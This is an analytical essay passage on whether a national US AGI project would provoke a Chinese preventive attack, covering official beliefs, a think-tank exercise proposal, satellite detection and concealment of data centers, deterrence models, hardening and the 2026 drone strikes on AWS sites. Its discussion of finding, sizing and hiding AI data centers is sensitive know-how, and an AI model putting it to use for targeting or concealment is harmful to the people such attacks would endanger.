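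Some Chinese experts discuss AI dangers that cross borders. In an essay published by the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao Qian writes that no country can manage the most serious AI risks alone, including those from cyber operations, biological research and autonomous weapons. She recommends putting AI safety on the agenda of high-level talks between the two countries. Someone can therefore take these risks seriously and conclude that China should negotiate.

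### What Beijing appears to believe

The public evidence about Chinese policy is mostly about whether China wants AGI. Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and finds that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

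Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces official interest in AGI to a 2018 Politburo session, at which Xi Jinping presented frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power. Beijing's city government and other local governments began to set up AGI initiatives in 2020. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan, which the Jamestown analysis interprets as adding AGI-related targets to the country's modernization goals. On this reading, the central government wants both frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy, and expects each to help the other.

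In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan acknowledges that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI. But he says that policymakers and the industry as a whole are more focused on several other AI races, including one to make models more efficient.

Part of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what AGI is. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese researchers who want machines to reach human-level intelligence by acting in the physical world and learning from the results. An analyst who looked only for an American-style race to automate AI research would miss this work. If Chinese leaders expect AGI to arrive through robots, they might see less danger in an American project built around language models.

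A government can pursue AGI for growth and prestige, as many have pursued space programs, without thinking it will be conquered if a rival gets it first. The Jamestown evidence shows official ambition, but it would support the first premise much better if it included a Chinese leader or military planner describing American AGI as a threat to the survival of the state.

The lack of such statements is only weak evidence that Chinese leaders are unafraid, since governments seldom publish their worst fears. But the claim that China would certainly see an American project as a threat to its survival is a prediction about what its leaders will come to believe.

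### What Americans appear to believe

The belief that AGI could decide the rivalry is easier to document in the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how ideas about rapid AI progress and a decisive advantage spread among policymakers after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when senior Biden administration officials grew more concerned about AGI. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Commission, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover".

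AI companies make similar arguments. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls and from training its models on the outputs of American ones. It calls such a lead enormously advantageous. Chinese analysts who regard American companies as arms of the state might read this as a statement of national strategy.

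These statements are far from a plan to subjugate China. A first mover might want commercial profits, better defenses or more influence over global rules. But Chinese leaders have to judge how the United States would use a large lead, and American talk of locking in such a lead gives them a reason to assume the goal is subjugation.

### The premise with the roles reversed

Stokes's report also shows how an American strategist reasons when China might be the one to get AGI first. It divides the competition into four phases:

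1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One country is about to achieve it.
3. One country has it and the other does not.
4. Both countries have it.

The phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't tell that it has arrived. The risk of a preventive attack is highest in the second phase, because the country that is behind may think it has a last chance to act.

Stokes advises the US government to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. This is the first premise with the United States as the rival. An American strategist thinks Chinese AGI might be dangerous enough to justify stopping it by force, and a Chinese strategist could plausibly think the same about an American project.

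Stokes takes this position even though he doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. He wants a plan because he sees a dangerous outcome as a serious possibility. This supports the view that fear can influence policy even when no one is sure that a decisive advantage exists. It does not show that either government would attack, since an exercise is meant to test whether an option makes sense, and the players may decide that it doesn't.

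### How the press reported Stokes's advice

The report came out on August 27, 2026, and attracted wide attention after Stokes spoke at an online event on September 3. Drawing on a South China Morning Post article, the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) ("'Utterly reckless': US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centers") that Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The options he described ranged from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers, possibly before China had achieved AGI.

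The CNAS report's recommendation is narrower than many headlines suggested. It calls for an exercise, names no weapon or target, and appears in the same list as advice to open diplomatic channels with China. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, a machine-written database entry, presented the discussion of an option as a proposal to carry it out. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 was more careful. Its headline, *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), says only that the think tank had put bombing on a list of options.

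Stokes does not predict whether or when AGI will arrive. In his report, he asks readers to suppose that it is imminent or already exists so that he can study the consequences. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, incorrectly writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable.

Wilkins also quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States. But the report's phases don't specify which country leads, so the passage could also describe a Chinese attack on an American project.

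Stokes himself did discuss military strikes, though, and acknowledged that they could start a full-scale war with China. One critic, William Hartung, who studies the arms industry for a watchdog group called the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be extremely reckless to strike data centers because of how China might someday use them.

### The Chinese reaction

Guancha condemned the idea but noted that a think tank report is not a US government decision. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, objected to treating AGI as a weapon at all. He contrasted it with nuclear weapons and compared it to the internet, a foundation for nearly all future technology. Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, quoted him in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) ("AI expert: reckless talk of attacking Chinese data centers shows America is anxious").

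If Chinese leaders share Peng's view, an American AGI project should look to them more like an economic challenge than a threat of conquest. But he was responding to a threat against Chinese data centers, which gave him good reason to stress their civilian uses. He might describe a secret American military project very differently.

Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, gave the harshest response. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* ("If the US military strikes Chinese data centers, China should hit back at targets on US soil", 2026), he argued that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate by attacking American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and firing conventionally armed long-range missiles at the United States. He also urged China to expand its arsenal past 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He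 said he was writing as a private citizen and wanted to deter a war.

Hu's article is about American intentions. He presents Stokes as typical of officials who move between government and think tanks, and says the United States might use force to preserve its economic and technological dominance if it expected China not to hit back. He does not suggest that American AGI would threaten China's survival, but his argument is relevant to the third belief in Patell and Guest's list, that the United States would want to trample its rivals. A Chinese reader who already suspected this could take Stokes's advice as confirmation, and would then have more reason to fear an American project before it had built anything.

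## Would the project be seen and understood?

A rival that fears an American AGI project can easily find its large facilities, but it also has to learn what the owners are training there, which is harder, and how close that work is to a dangerous threshold, which is harder still.

### Finding the buildings

The largest AI data centers can draw as much electricity as a city. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that in November 2026 the computing equipment could draw about 1,037 MW at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, 946 MW at Colossus 2, and 824 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

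These figures are rough, but precise enough for a rival choosing targets. About 80 percent of Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which would put New Carlisle between 740 and 1,450 MW and leaves the order of the top three uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff find such sites with commercial satellite images and public documents. They look for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation connecting it to the grid. Analysts can estimate capacity by counting the cooling units and their fans. Seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. A Chinese intelligence officer could do most of this work from China.

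The officer would also have time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and satellites can detect the land clearing at the start.

Epoch estimates that its public database covered only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the capacity it misses isn't necessarily secret. A closed government site might publish no permits, but it would still need power and cooling.

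### How much a government could hide

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a site must be to escape notice. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 AI chips that would match a site's computing power. Satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. The evidence for that threshold is thin, because it comes from one image-sorting program, which missed all four data centers below 10 MW in its sample and found every one above that size.

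Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

A site with 100,000 chips would have matched the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024. But Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since, making it more than ten times as big by late 2026. A secret site could therefore house a serious research program, but not a project that pooled most of a country's chips.

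Better chips will make the project easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a building of the same size and heat output can do more computation each year. They add that some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, which might let a state power a site without connecting it to the grid.

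A data center on the seabed would be easy to cool but hard to repair. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 150 MW. Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues think that only a rich state willing to accept long delays could manage this underwater, and that an underground site or one disguised as a factory is more likely.

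Chip purchases offer another way to find a secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to reduce the number of untraced chips to perhaps a million. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) argues that even classified programs have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes checking the suppliers of other specialized equipment too.

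These writers mostly have a treaty in mind, under which companies would hand over their sales records. China would have to steal Nvidia's.

### What the chips are doing

A data center looks much the same from above whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists compared images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis with their owners' announcements. The images revealed inconsistencies in the companies' accounts of construction, but they cannot show the chips or other equipment indoors.

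Electricity use doesn't reliably identify a data center either. Data centers draw a high, steady load all day, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too.

A saboteur who knows who owns a data center may still not know who uses it. Epoch often cannot tell, because the contracts are secret and several customers may share the building. Its records list SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user, so a saboteur who attacked the site to slow Elon Musk's company could slow a competitor instead.

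Hiring might reveal more. Hendrycks expects people to notice if top researchers disappear, but that would expose the project only if it moved them to a closed compound. If the government merged the existing companies instead, the researchers could keep their desks and the chips could stay where they were. Satellites would not reveal the merger, though news of it would surely get out.

To learn what a model is for, a rival needs spies or hackers, and so far the labs have been easy targets. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes Gladstone AI's 2025 finding that security at frontier labs had improved but remained "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". Shah and Feldman (2026) write in Lawfare that American and Chinese companies sometimes rent space in the same data center, which gives intruders an easier way in and could let them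 plant a device or alter the hardware.

A national project would probably improve this security, which is one of the main reasons to have one. China could then still see the same buildings from orbit but would know less about what was happening inside.

### The observability objection

Suppose the spies do get in. They still have to judge how close the project is to a system that could upset the balance of power. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay at AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that states are likely to get this wrong. He gives four reasons:

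- **Poor indicators.** Chips, computing power and data centers are easy to count, but a better algorithm, model design or way of learning from data may matter as much and leave no physical trace.
- **Speed.** A breakthrough could come before a rival had noticed and understood the signs.
- **Dispersion.** At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, some at several sites, and a rival would have to watch them all.
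- **The spying itself.** Monitoring a project and stealing from it look alike, so espionage could raise tensions. The target might also spread false information to seem further behind than it is.

A state could therefore attack too early, too late or in the wrong place. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence and sabotages it. In the opposite error, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Fear of missing something could also escalate, because if each side expected the other to attack on suspicion, each would have a reason to attack first.

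Arnold's main evidence is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials and investors in January 2025 because it needed much less money and hardware than its American counterparts. R1 shows that outsiders can underestimate a lab if they judge it by how many chips it has. But it roughly matched an American model that was already on sale, so it is weaker evidence that a lab could get far ahead of every rival with few chips and no warning.

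Small training runs might make such a leap possible. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish between the huge initial run that creates a model and the "post-training" that improves it. A rival could probably detect the initial run and interfere with it. If dangerous abilities came from a little post-training on an existing model, the rival might get almost no warning. Barnett and Scher conclude that a standoff is stable only if states can detect and stop dangerous work faster than a rival can finish it in secret.

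Arnold's point about dispersion applies differently to a national project. Replacing a dozen labs with one organization would give Chinese intelligence fewer places to watch, though they would be better guarded.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, not with deterrence in particular. They accept that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken attacks, but say their proposals for transparency and verification would reduce that danger.

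They are right that China would be just as ignorant if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. But the threat of sabotage makes the problem worse by rewarding a builder for hiding its work. If, as they concede, rivals cannot see clearly, it is more plausible that a national project could provoke an attack, because a frightened state may not wait for proof, but less plausible that rivals will hold one another back in an orderly standoff.

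### No clear red line

Deterrence usually needs a line that the other side knows not to cross. AI progress has no single, unmistakable event like a nuclear strike to serve as that line. Delaney describes how the United States could exploit this by "salami-slicing", adding a few more chips and training a slightly larger model each time so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the line is an intelligence recursion. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague to serve as one, but deny that deterrence needs precision. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. States can clarify what they will tolerate by talking, or through mild sabotage if talks fail.

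Delaney makes a similar point about Russian jets and drones near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, and the uncertainty makes it more cautious.

In both examples, however, the provocation is easy to see, and only the response is uncertain. Everyone notices a blackout, and radar picks up a jet. With a recursion, a rival may not know whether the provocation has happened. Full automation also happens gradually, and a lab that kept a few people to approve the machines' work could truthfully say that humans were still involved. So ambiguity may well make a builder cautious, but it does little to help the rival decide when to act.

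David Abecassis thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney thinks the danger of attack is greatest in that middle range, because a very fast recursion would take China by surprise and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Even if the recursion took six months, China would have less time than that to respond, because it would first have to find out that the recursion had begun.

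### When a hidden arms program leads to war

Many theories hold that a large, rapid shift in power is enough to cause a preventive war, since the rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most such shifts come from a decision to arm rather than from ordinary economic growth. A rival can try to deter that decision by threatening to attack. Whether this keeps the peace depends on how well the rival can tell if the other state has decided to arm.

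A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the project were finished and 30 if it attacked, and that an attack always works.

1. If the rival can see everything, it will attack any project, because losing 30 is better than losing 100. The builder knows this and doesn't build, so there is no war.
2. If an attack would cost the rival 120, it will put up with the project. There is still no war.
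3. Now suppose an attack costs 30 again, but the rival can see nothing. If it never attacked, the builder would finish the project in secret and present it as a fait accompli.
4. The rival therefore attacks on suspicion whenever it thinks the chance of a secret project is above 30 percent, the point at which the expected loss equals the cost of attacking.
5. Neither side can settle on a predictable policy. The only stable outcome is for the builder to build 30 percent of the time and for the rival to attack often enough to make building a gamble. Since the rival is attacking blind, 70 percent of its attacks hit a country that was building nothing.

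If the attacker had to give up only 10 to attack, the builder would build 10 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. They illustrate their theory with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified by citing weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

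Visibility can therefore protect a country. Suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance of a secret project, and its spies would find such a project 90 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 9 percent, too low to justify an attack in which the rival loses 30. If they would find a project only half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 33 percent, and the rival attacks without any evidence. A country that is not racing to superintelligence has good reason to let its rivals look for a project, for instance by accepting inspections.

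If a country is racing to build AGI, a visible project gives its rival a target. In the model this does not cause a war, because the builder foresees the attack and stops, but real governments may not. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and American leaders might assume the next one was a bluff too.

AI also fits the model imperfectly, because a rival can see the data center but not what its owner has decided to use it for.

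*Peaceful Uncertainty* offers a more hopeful view. Its model drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift, and has them estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. By this logic, Chinese leaders who were unsure how AGI would change the balance of power might wait and see. That is plausible if progress is gradual, but less reassuring for an intelligence recursion, where past capabilities would be a poor guide to future ones.

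### An announced project

Stargate, OpenAI's private data center program, shows how much outsiders can learn about a project that its owners have announced. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* tracks the program site by site. In Shackelford County, Texas, a developer is building a ten-building campus that should reach 2,000 MW in late 2028, and satellite images show workers putting the roof on the first building. At Abilene, OpenAI dropped a planned expansion, and Microsoft has since joined a project next door.

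A national project on this scale would be equally easy to follow. China would know about it long before the project could train anything, and would have time to threaten, negotiate or speed up its own work. This is close to the transparent case in the model, in which a credible threat could stop the project without a war.

But China would know the project's location and aim without knowing its progress. The Osirak reactor's approaching start-up gave Israel a deadline for bombing it. A data center's opening is a poor deadline, because the chips inside might spend years on harmless work or start on dangerous work in the first week. China could be tempted to act early because it would not recognize the last safe moment.

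### A secret project that leaks

China would learn from a leak that the project existed and that the United States had tried to hide it. Chinese leaders would ask what else they had missed. A threat might have dissuaded the builders early on, but by the time of the leak they would have spent the money and perhaps made most of the progress.

The nuclear record suggests that a leak can lead to an attack but doesn't have to. Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in September 2007, a few months after its spies obtained photographs from inside. Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow became public in 2009, and nobody bombed it until 2025. In both cases, the attacker could estimate how far the work was from a bomb. A leak about an AI project might reveal its location and budget but not how far it was from AGI.

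### A commercial data center mistaken for a state project

A rival could also attack a data center that has nothing to do with a national project. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, a Brookings paper, describes a partial precedent. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East in response to Operation Epic Fury, an American military campaign. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

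Iran was already at war, and it did not claim that Amazon was building AGI there. Its stated reason may have been an excuse to hit a convenient target. Still, private ownership did not protect the buildings, and commercial customers lost service along with any military ones.

The same confusion could arise in peacetime if a US national project rented space from cloud companies, as the Commission's plan for multiyear contracts would allow. China could not tell from outside which data halls the government was using. It might attack several to be sure of hitting the right one, or attack a company's ordinary expansion because it believed the secret project had moved there.

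## Could an attack stop the project?

An attack would more likely delay an AGI project than end it, so a rival has to consider how much time an attack would gain. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and an attack sets the American project back nine months. China is then three months ahead, provided the United States doesn't retaliate. If the American lead is two years, the same attack leaves the United States 15 months ahead, and China has risked a war for little gain.

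*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals could disable a project relatively easily. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) partly agrees. It says that no developer can currently fend off sabotage or missiles from a well-equipped state, and that either could stop work at a particular data center almost at once. But it notes that states with strong cyber forces have seldom managed to severely damage a chosen target, even in open war. Hackers may therefore get into a project easily without delaying it much.

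### One site or many

A government could put the whole project in one compound or spread it over many sites. One compound is easier to defend because the guards, air defenses and best security staff can all be there. If the project is spread out, each site needs its own perimeter and trusted staff, and the network between the sites needs protection too.

If the project occupied a single compound, one strike could destroy all its capacity. With ten equal sites, the same strike would destroy a tenth. If the project can spread its work across the sites, a training run with 100 days left would take about 111 days on the remaining nine, or 200 days if an attacker destroyed five. To stop the run completely, the attacker would have to hit all ten sites, which would be too large an attack to pass as a limited warning.

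Dispersion helps less against hackers. If all ten sites run the same software, one flaw could expose every one of them.

A project housed in a single compound would also take longest to recover. Developers have been building the largest AI data centers in under two years, but a project that had lost its only site couldn't train large models in the meantime. It would also need new chips. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, whose company resells Amazon's cloud services, says people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. A dispersed project would need just as long to replace each lost site, but could keep working at the others.

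Recovery also depends on how much computing capacity the country has outside the project. A government that had left private companies running could take over some of their data centers after an attack, but one that had moved most of the country's chips into its own compound would have no such reserve.

All this assumes that a project can train one model across several sites, known as distributed training. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and distance slows the exchange. Google nevertheless trained its first Gemini Ultra model across more than one data center in 2023. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that progress in distributed training, along with better chips and algorithms, will eventually make it possible to go beyond today's frontier without huge data centers.

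TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in the United Arab Emirates, expects the country to move from large cloud campuses to dozens of smaller, hardened sites in less obvious places, so that no attacker could easily disable the whole network. Those sites would store and serve data, which is much easier to split up than a frontier training run.

### Burying the data centers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government could not protect the project by building it underground. They say nobody can currently defend a surface data center against hypersonic missiles, which can maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound. But they estimate that burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and expanding it tenfold later would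 be prohibitively so. The longer construction would give saboteurs more opportunities, and hackers and disloyal staff could still do damage once the site opened.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite no source for the three-to-five figure. Larry Hall, who owns Survival Condo, a Kansas company that sells space in bunkers, gives a much lower estimate. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), he estimates that an underground data center would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building on the surface. He also estimates that it would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. An underground shell the size of a city block might cost $200 million, not including power, cooling or servers.

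Hall has a commercial interest in making bunkers sound practical, and most of his clients want something smaller than a city block. His figures may not hold for a site that draws as much power as a large city. The gap between the two estimates still matters because it determines whether burial is worth the time it takes.

Suppose a surface site takes two years to build, and rebuilding after an attack would delay the project by another two. If building underground takes three to five times as long, it adds four to eight years to avoid a two-year delay, so the government would do better to build on the surface and accept the risk. If building underground adds only one year, it saves time on average if the chance of an attack is above 50 percent. This calculation assumes that the bunker works and that the attacker strikes a surface site only once. If the attacker might strike again, building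 underground looks better.

Cheaper kinds of hardening exist. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimates that perimeter walls and protection for servers would add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). Such measures might limit the damage from a drone but would do little against a direct hit from a large missile. Chris McGuire, a technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, has suggested that data centers in the Middle East may need missile defenses. According to Jones, the analyst Jesse Marks argues that a data center is no more vulnerable to missiles than an oil refinery or a desalination plant, and that Gulf states have long defended both.

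A missile defense can be useful even if some missiles get through. If it forces a rival to fire 20 missiles instead of two, the rival can no longer present the attack as limited. That might deter a government that wanted to delay the project without starting a war, though it would do less to deter one that already expected war.

### How better cyber defense could make attacks more violent

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state-backed project to have much better security than today's companies. It could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its own software, and better surveillance could help it catch saboteurs. If the project became nearly immune to hacking and covert sabotage, a rival that still wanted to stop it could only do so with missiles.

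They consider this dangerously unstable. In their example, a government wrongly believes that its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data center. It may believe this because the opponent has begun to hide its work. With no milder option, the government considers firing missiles at the building, which could start a nuclear war.

This could happen even if the project's defenses are imperfect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it would be enough for some rivals to lack the skill to break in, or for a successful cyberattack to do too little damage. A state with weak cyber forces may already lack that skill.

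A rival whose hackers had failed might also give up. A government that wanted to slow the United States at little risk probably would, since it was never willing to bomb anyone. A government convinced that its survival was at stake might turn to missiles. Better cyber defense would therefore probably reduce the number of attacks but make a larger share of them violent. Whether that makes the world safer depends on how many governments believe their survival is at stake.

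The paradox is a particular problem for a national project, because many of the measures that would protect its model weights from theft would also keep out saboteurs. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will help hackers or defenders more. If it helps hackers more, covert sabotage will remain possible and the paradox will not arise.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

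Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two of its sites in the UAE and another drone landed near one of its sites in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. Two of the three zones in AWS's UAE operation went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of AWS's size.

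Customers across the region noticed the disruption at once. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists failures in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. The American military also uses AWS, but nobody outside it knows whether the attacks affected its work.

Recovery has been slow:

- On April 1 Iran struck an AWS site in Bahrain again and started a fire, as News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reported.
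- On April 30 Amazon said that restoring its UAE services would take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).
- On July 21 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data center infrastructure in Bahrain. BTW Media noted that AWS's Bahrain operation was already down. Satellite images that month showed damage to two Amazon sites there.
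- On September 15 AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, as Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported. It gave no date for restoring service.

Bahrain was attacked repeatedly, so the UAE is a better measure of what a single strike can do. More than six months after a drone strike there, AWS had given up on recovering the data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Evidently, something less than a direct hit from a large missile can put a data center out of use for half a year.

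Most AWS customers were back at work much sooner. Haranas reports that they restored backups or copied their data to other regions. A bank can rent a few spare servers in Europe at short notice. A frontier training project could also back up or copy its data, but it would struggle to find another site of the same size because nobody keeps a gigawatt of AI chips idle.

Iran gave the same motive for the March and April strikes, saying that the data centers supported the American military. Iranian media had named the Bahrain site as the deliberate target of the March strike, but Amazon said the drones directly hit only sites in the UAE.

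*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran's strikes were also meant to make people hesitate over the UAE's plans for AI infrastructure, and that they failed. The evidence since then is mixed. In September the developer of a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi said it was on track to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. But OpenAI, which had been due to take a fifth of the campus, had still not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

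Even if Soliman is right about the motive, the strikes are weak evidence of whether a country would attack to stop AGI. Iran was already under bombardment, so hitting a data center added little to the danger it faced, whereas China would be starting a war.

The Gulf is within easy range of Iranian drones, but most large American data centers are thousands of miles from China. A physical attack from Chinese territory would probably need long-range missiles, and American commanders might not know whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

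### Osirak and Stuxnet

Attacks on nuclear programs offer a longer record of how much time an attacker can gain. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq never built a bomb. For years, many people treated the raid as proof that preventive attacks work.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, challenged this view in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that before the raid, Iraq had no dedicated weapons program but was drifting toward the option of building a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and foreign engineers and inspectors could have noticed a diversion of nuclear material. After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed far more people and money to a secret weapons program based on enriching uranium. This route was slower and technically harder, and the program was very inefficient, but by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was close to being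 able to build a weapon.

Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor closed one route to a bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another. The raid's defenders can fairly reply that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have progressed toward a bomb if Israel had left the reactor alone.

An attack on American AI could have a similar effect. If the United States had only a loose program of contracts with private companies, a Chinese strike could persuade Congress to fund a closed, heavily defended crash project. China might gain a year and then face a rival that was better protected and much more hostile.

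The Stuxnet worm is the best-known case of covert cyber sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. That was roughly a tenth of the machines installed there, and Iran replaced them within months.

Estimates of the delay vary widely. American officials told David Sanger of the New York Times in 2012 that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the worm might have temporarily slowed the growth of Iran's enrichment program but did not set it back, and that discovering the worm may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses. The officials had a reason to present the operation as a success, while Barzashka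 relied on public inspection data, which cannot show how fast Iran would have expanded enrichment without the worm.

Covert sabotage of an AI project would raise the same measurement problem. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one if they discover tampering. If the sabotage began ten weeks before anyone noticed, the project would lose about ten weeks, plus the time spent checking its systems. The delay therefore depends mostly on how long the sabotage stays hidden. Training runs are unpredictable, which might hide the sabotage for some time, but a second attempt would probably be harder once the developers knew what to look for.

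### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including the buried plant at Fordow. The attackers controlled the air and had some of the most powerful conventional bombs in existence, but officials still disagreed widely about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported the first American intelligence assessment, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects several that followed. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports a later one.

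| Source of the estimate | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 25, 2025 | A delay of "many years" in Iran's ability to build weapons |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | June 29, 2025 | Iran could enrich uranium again within months |
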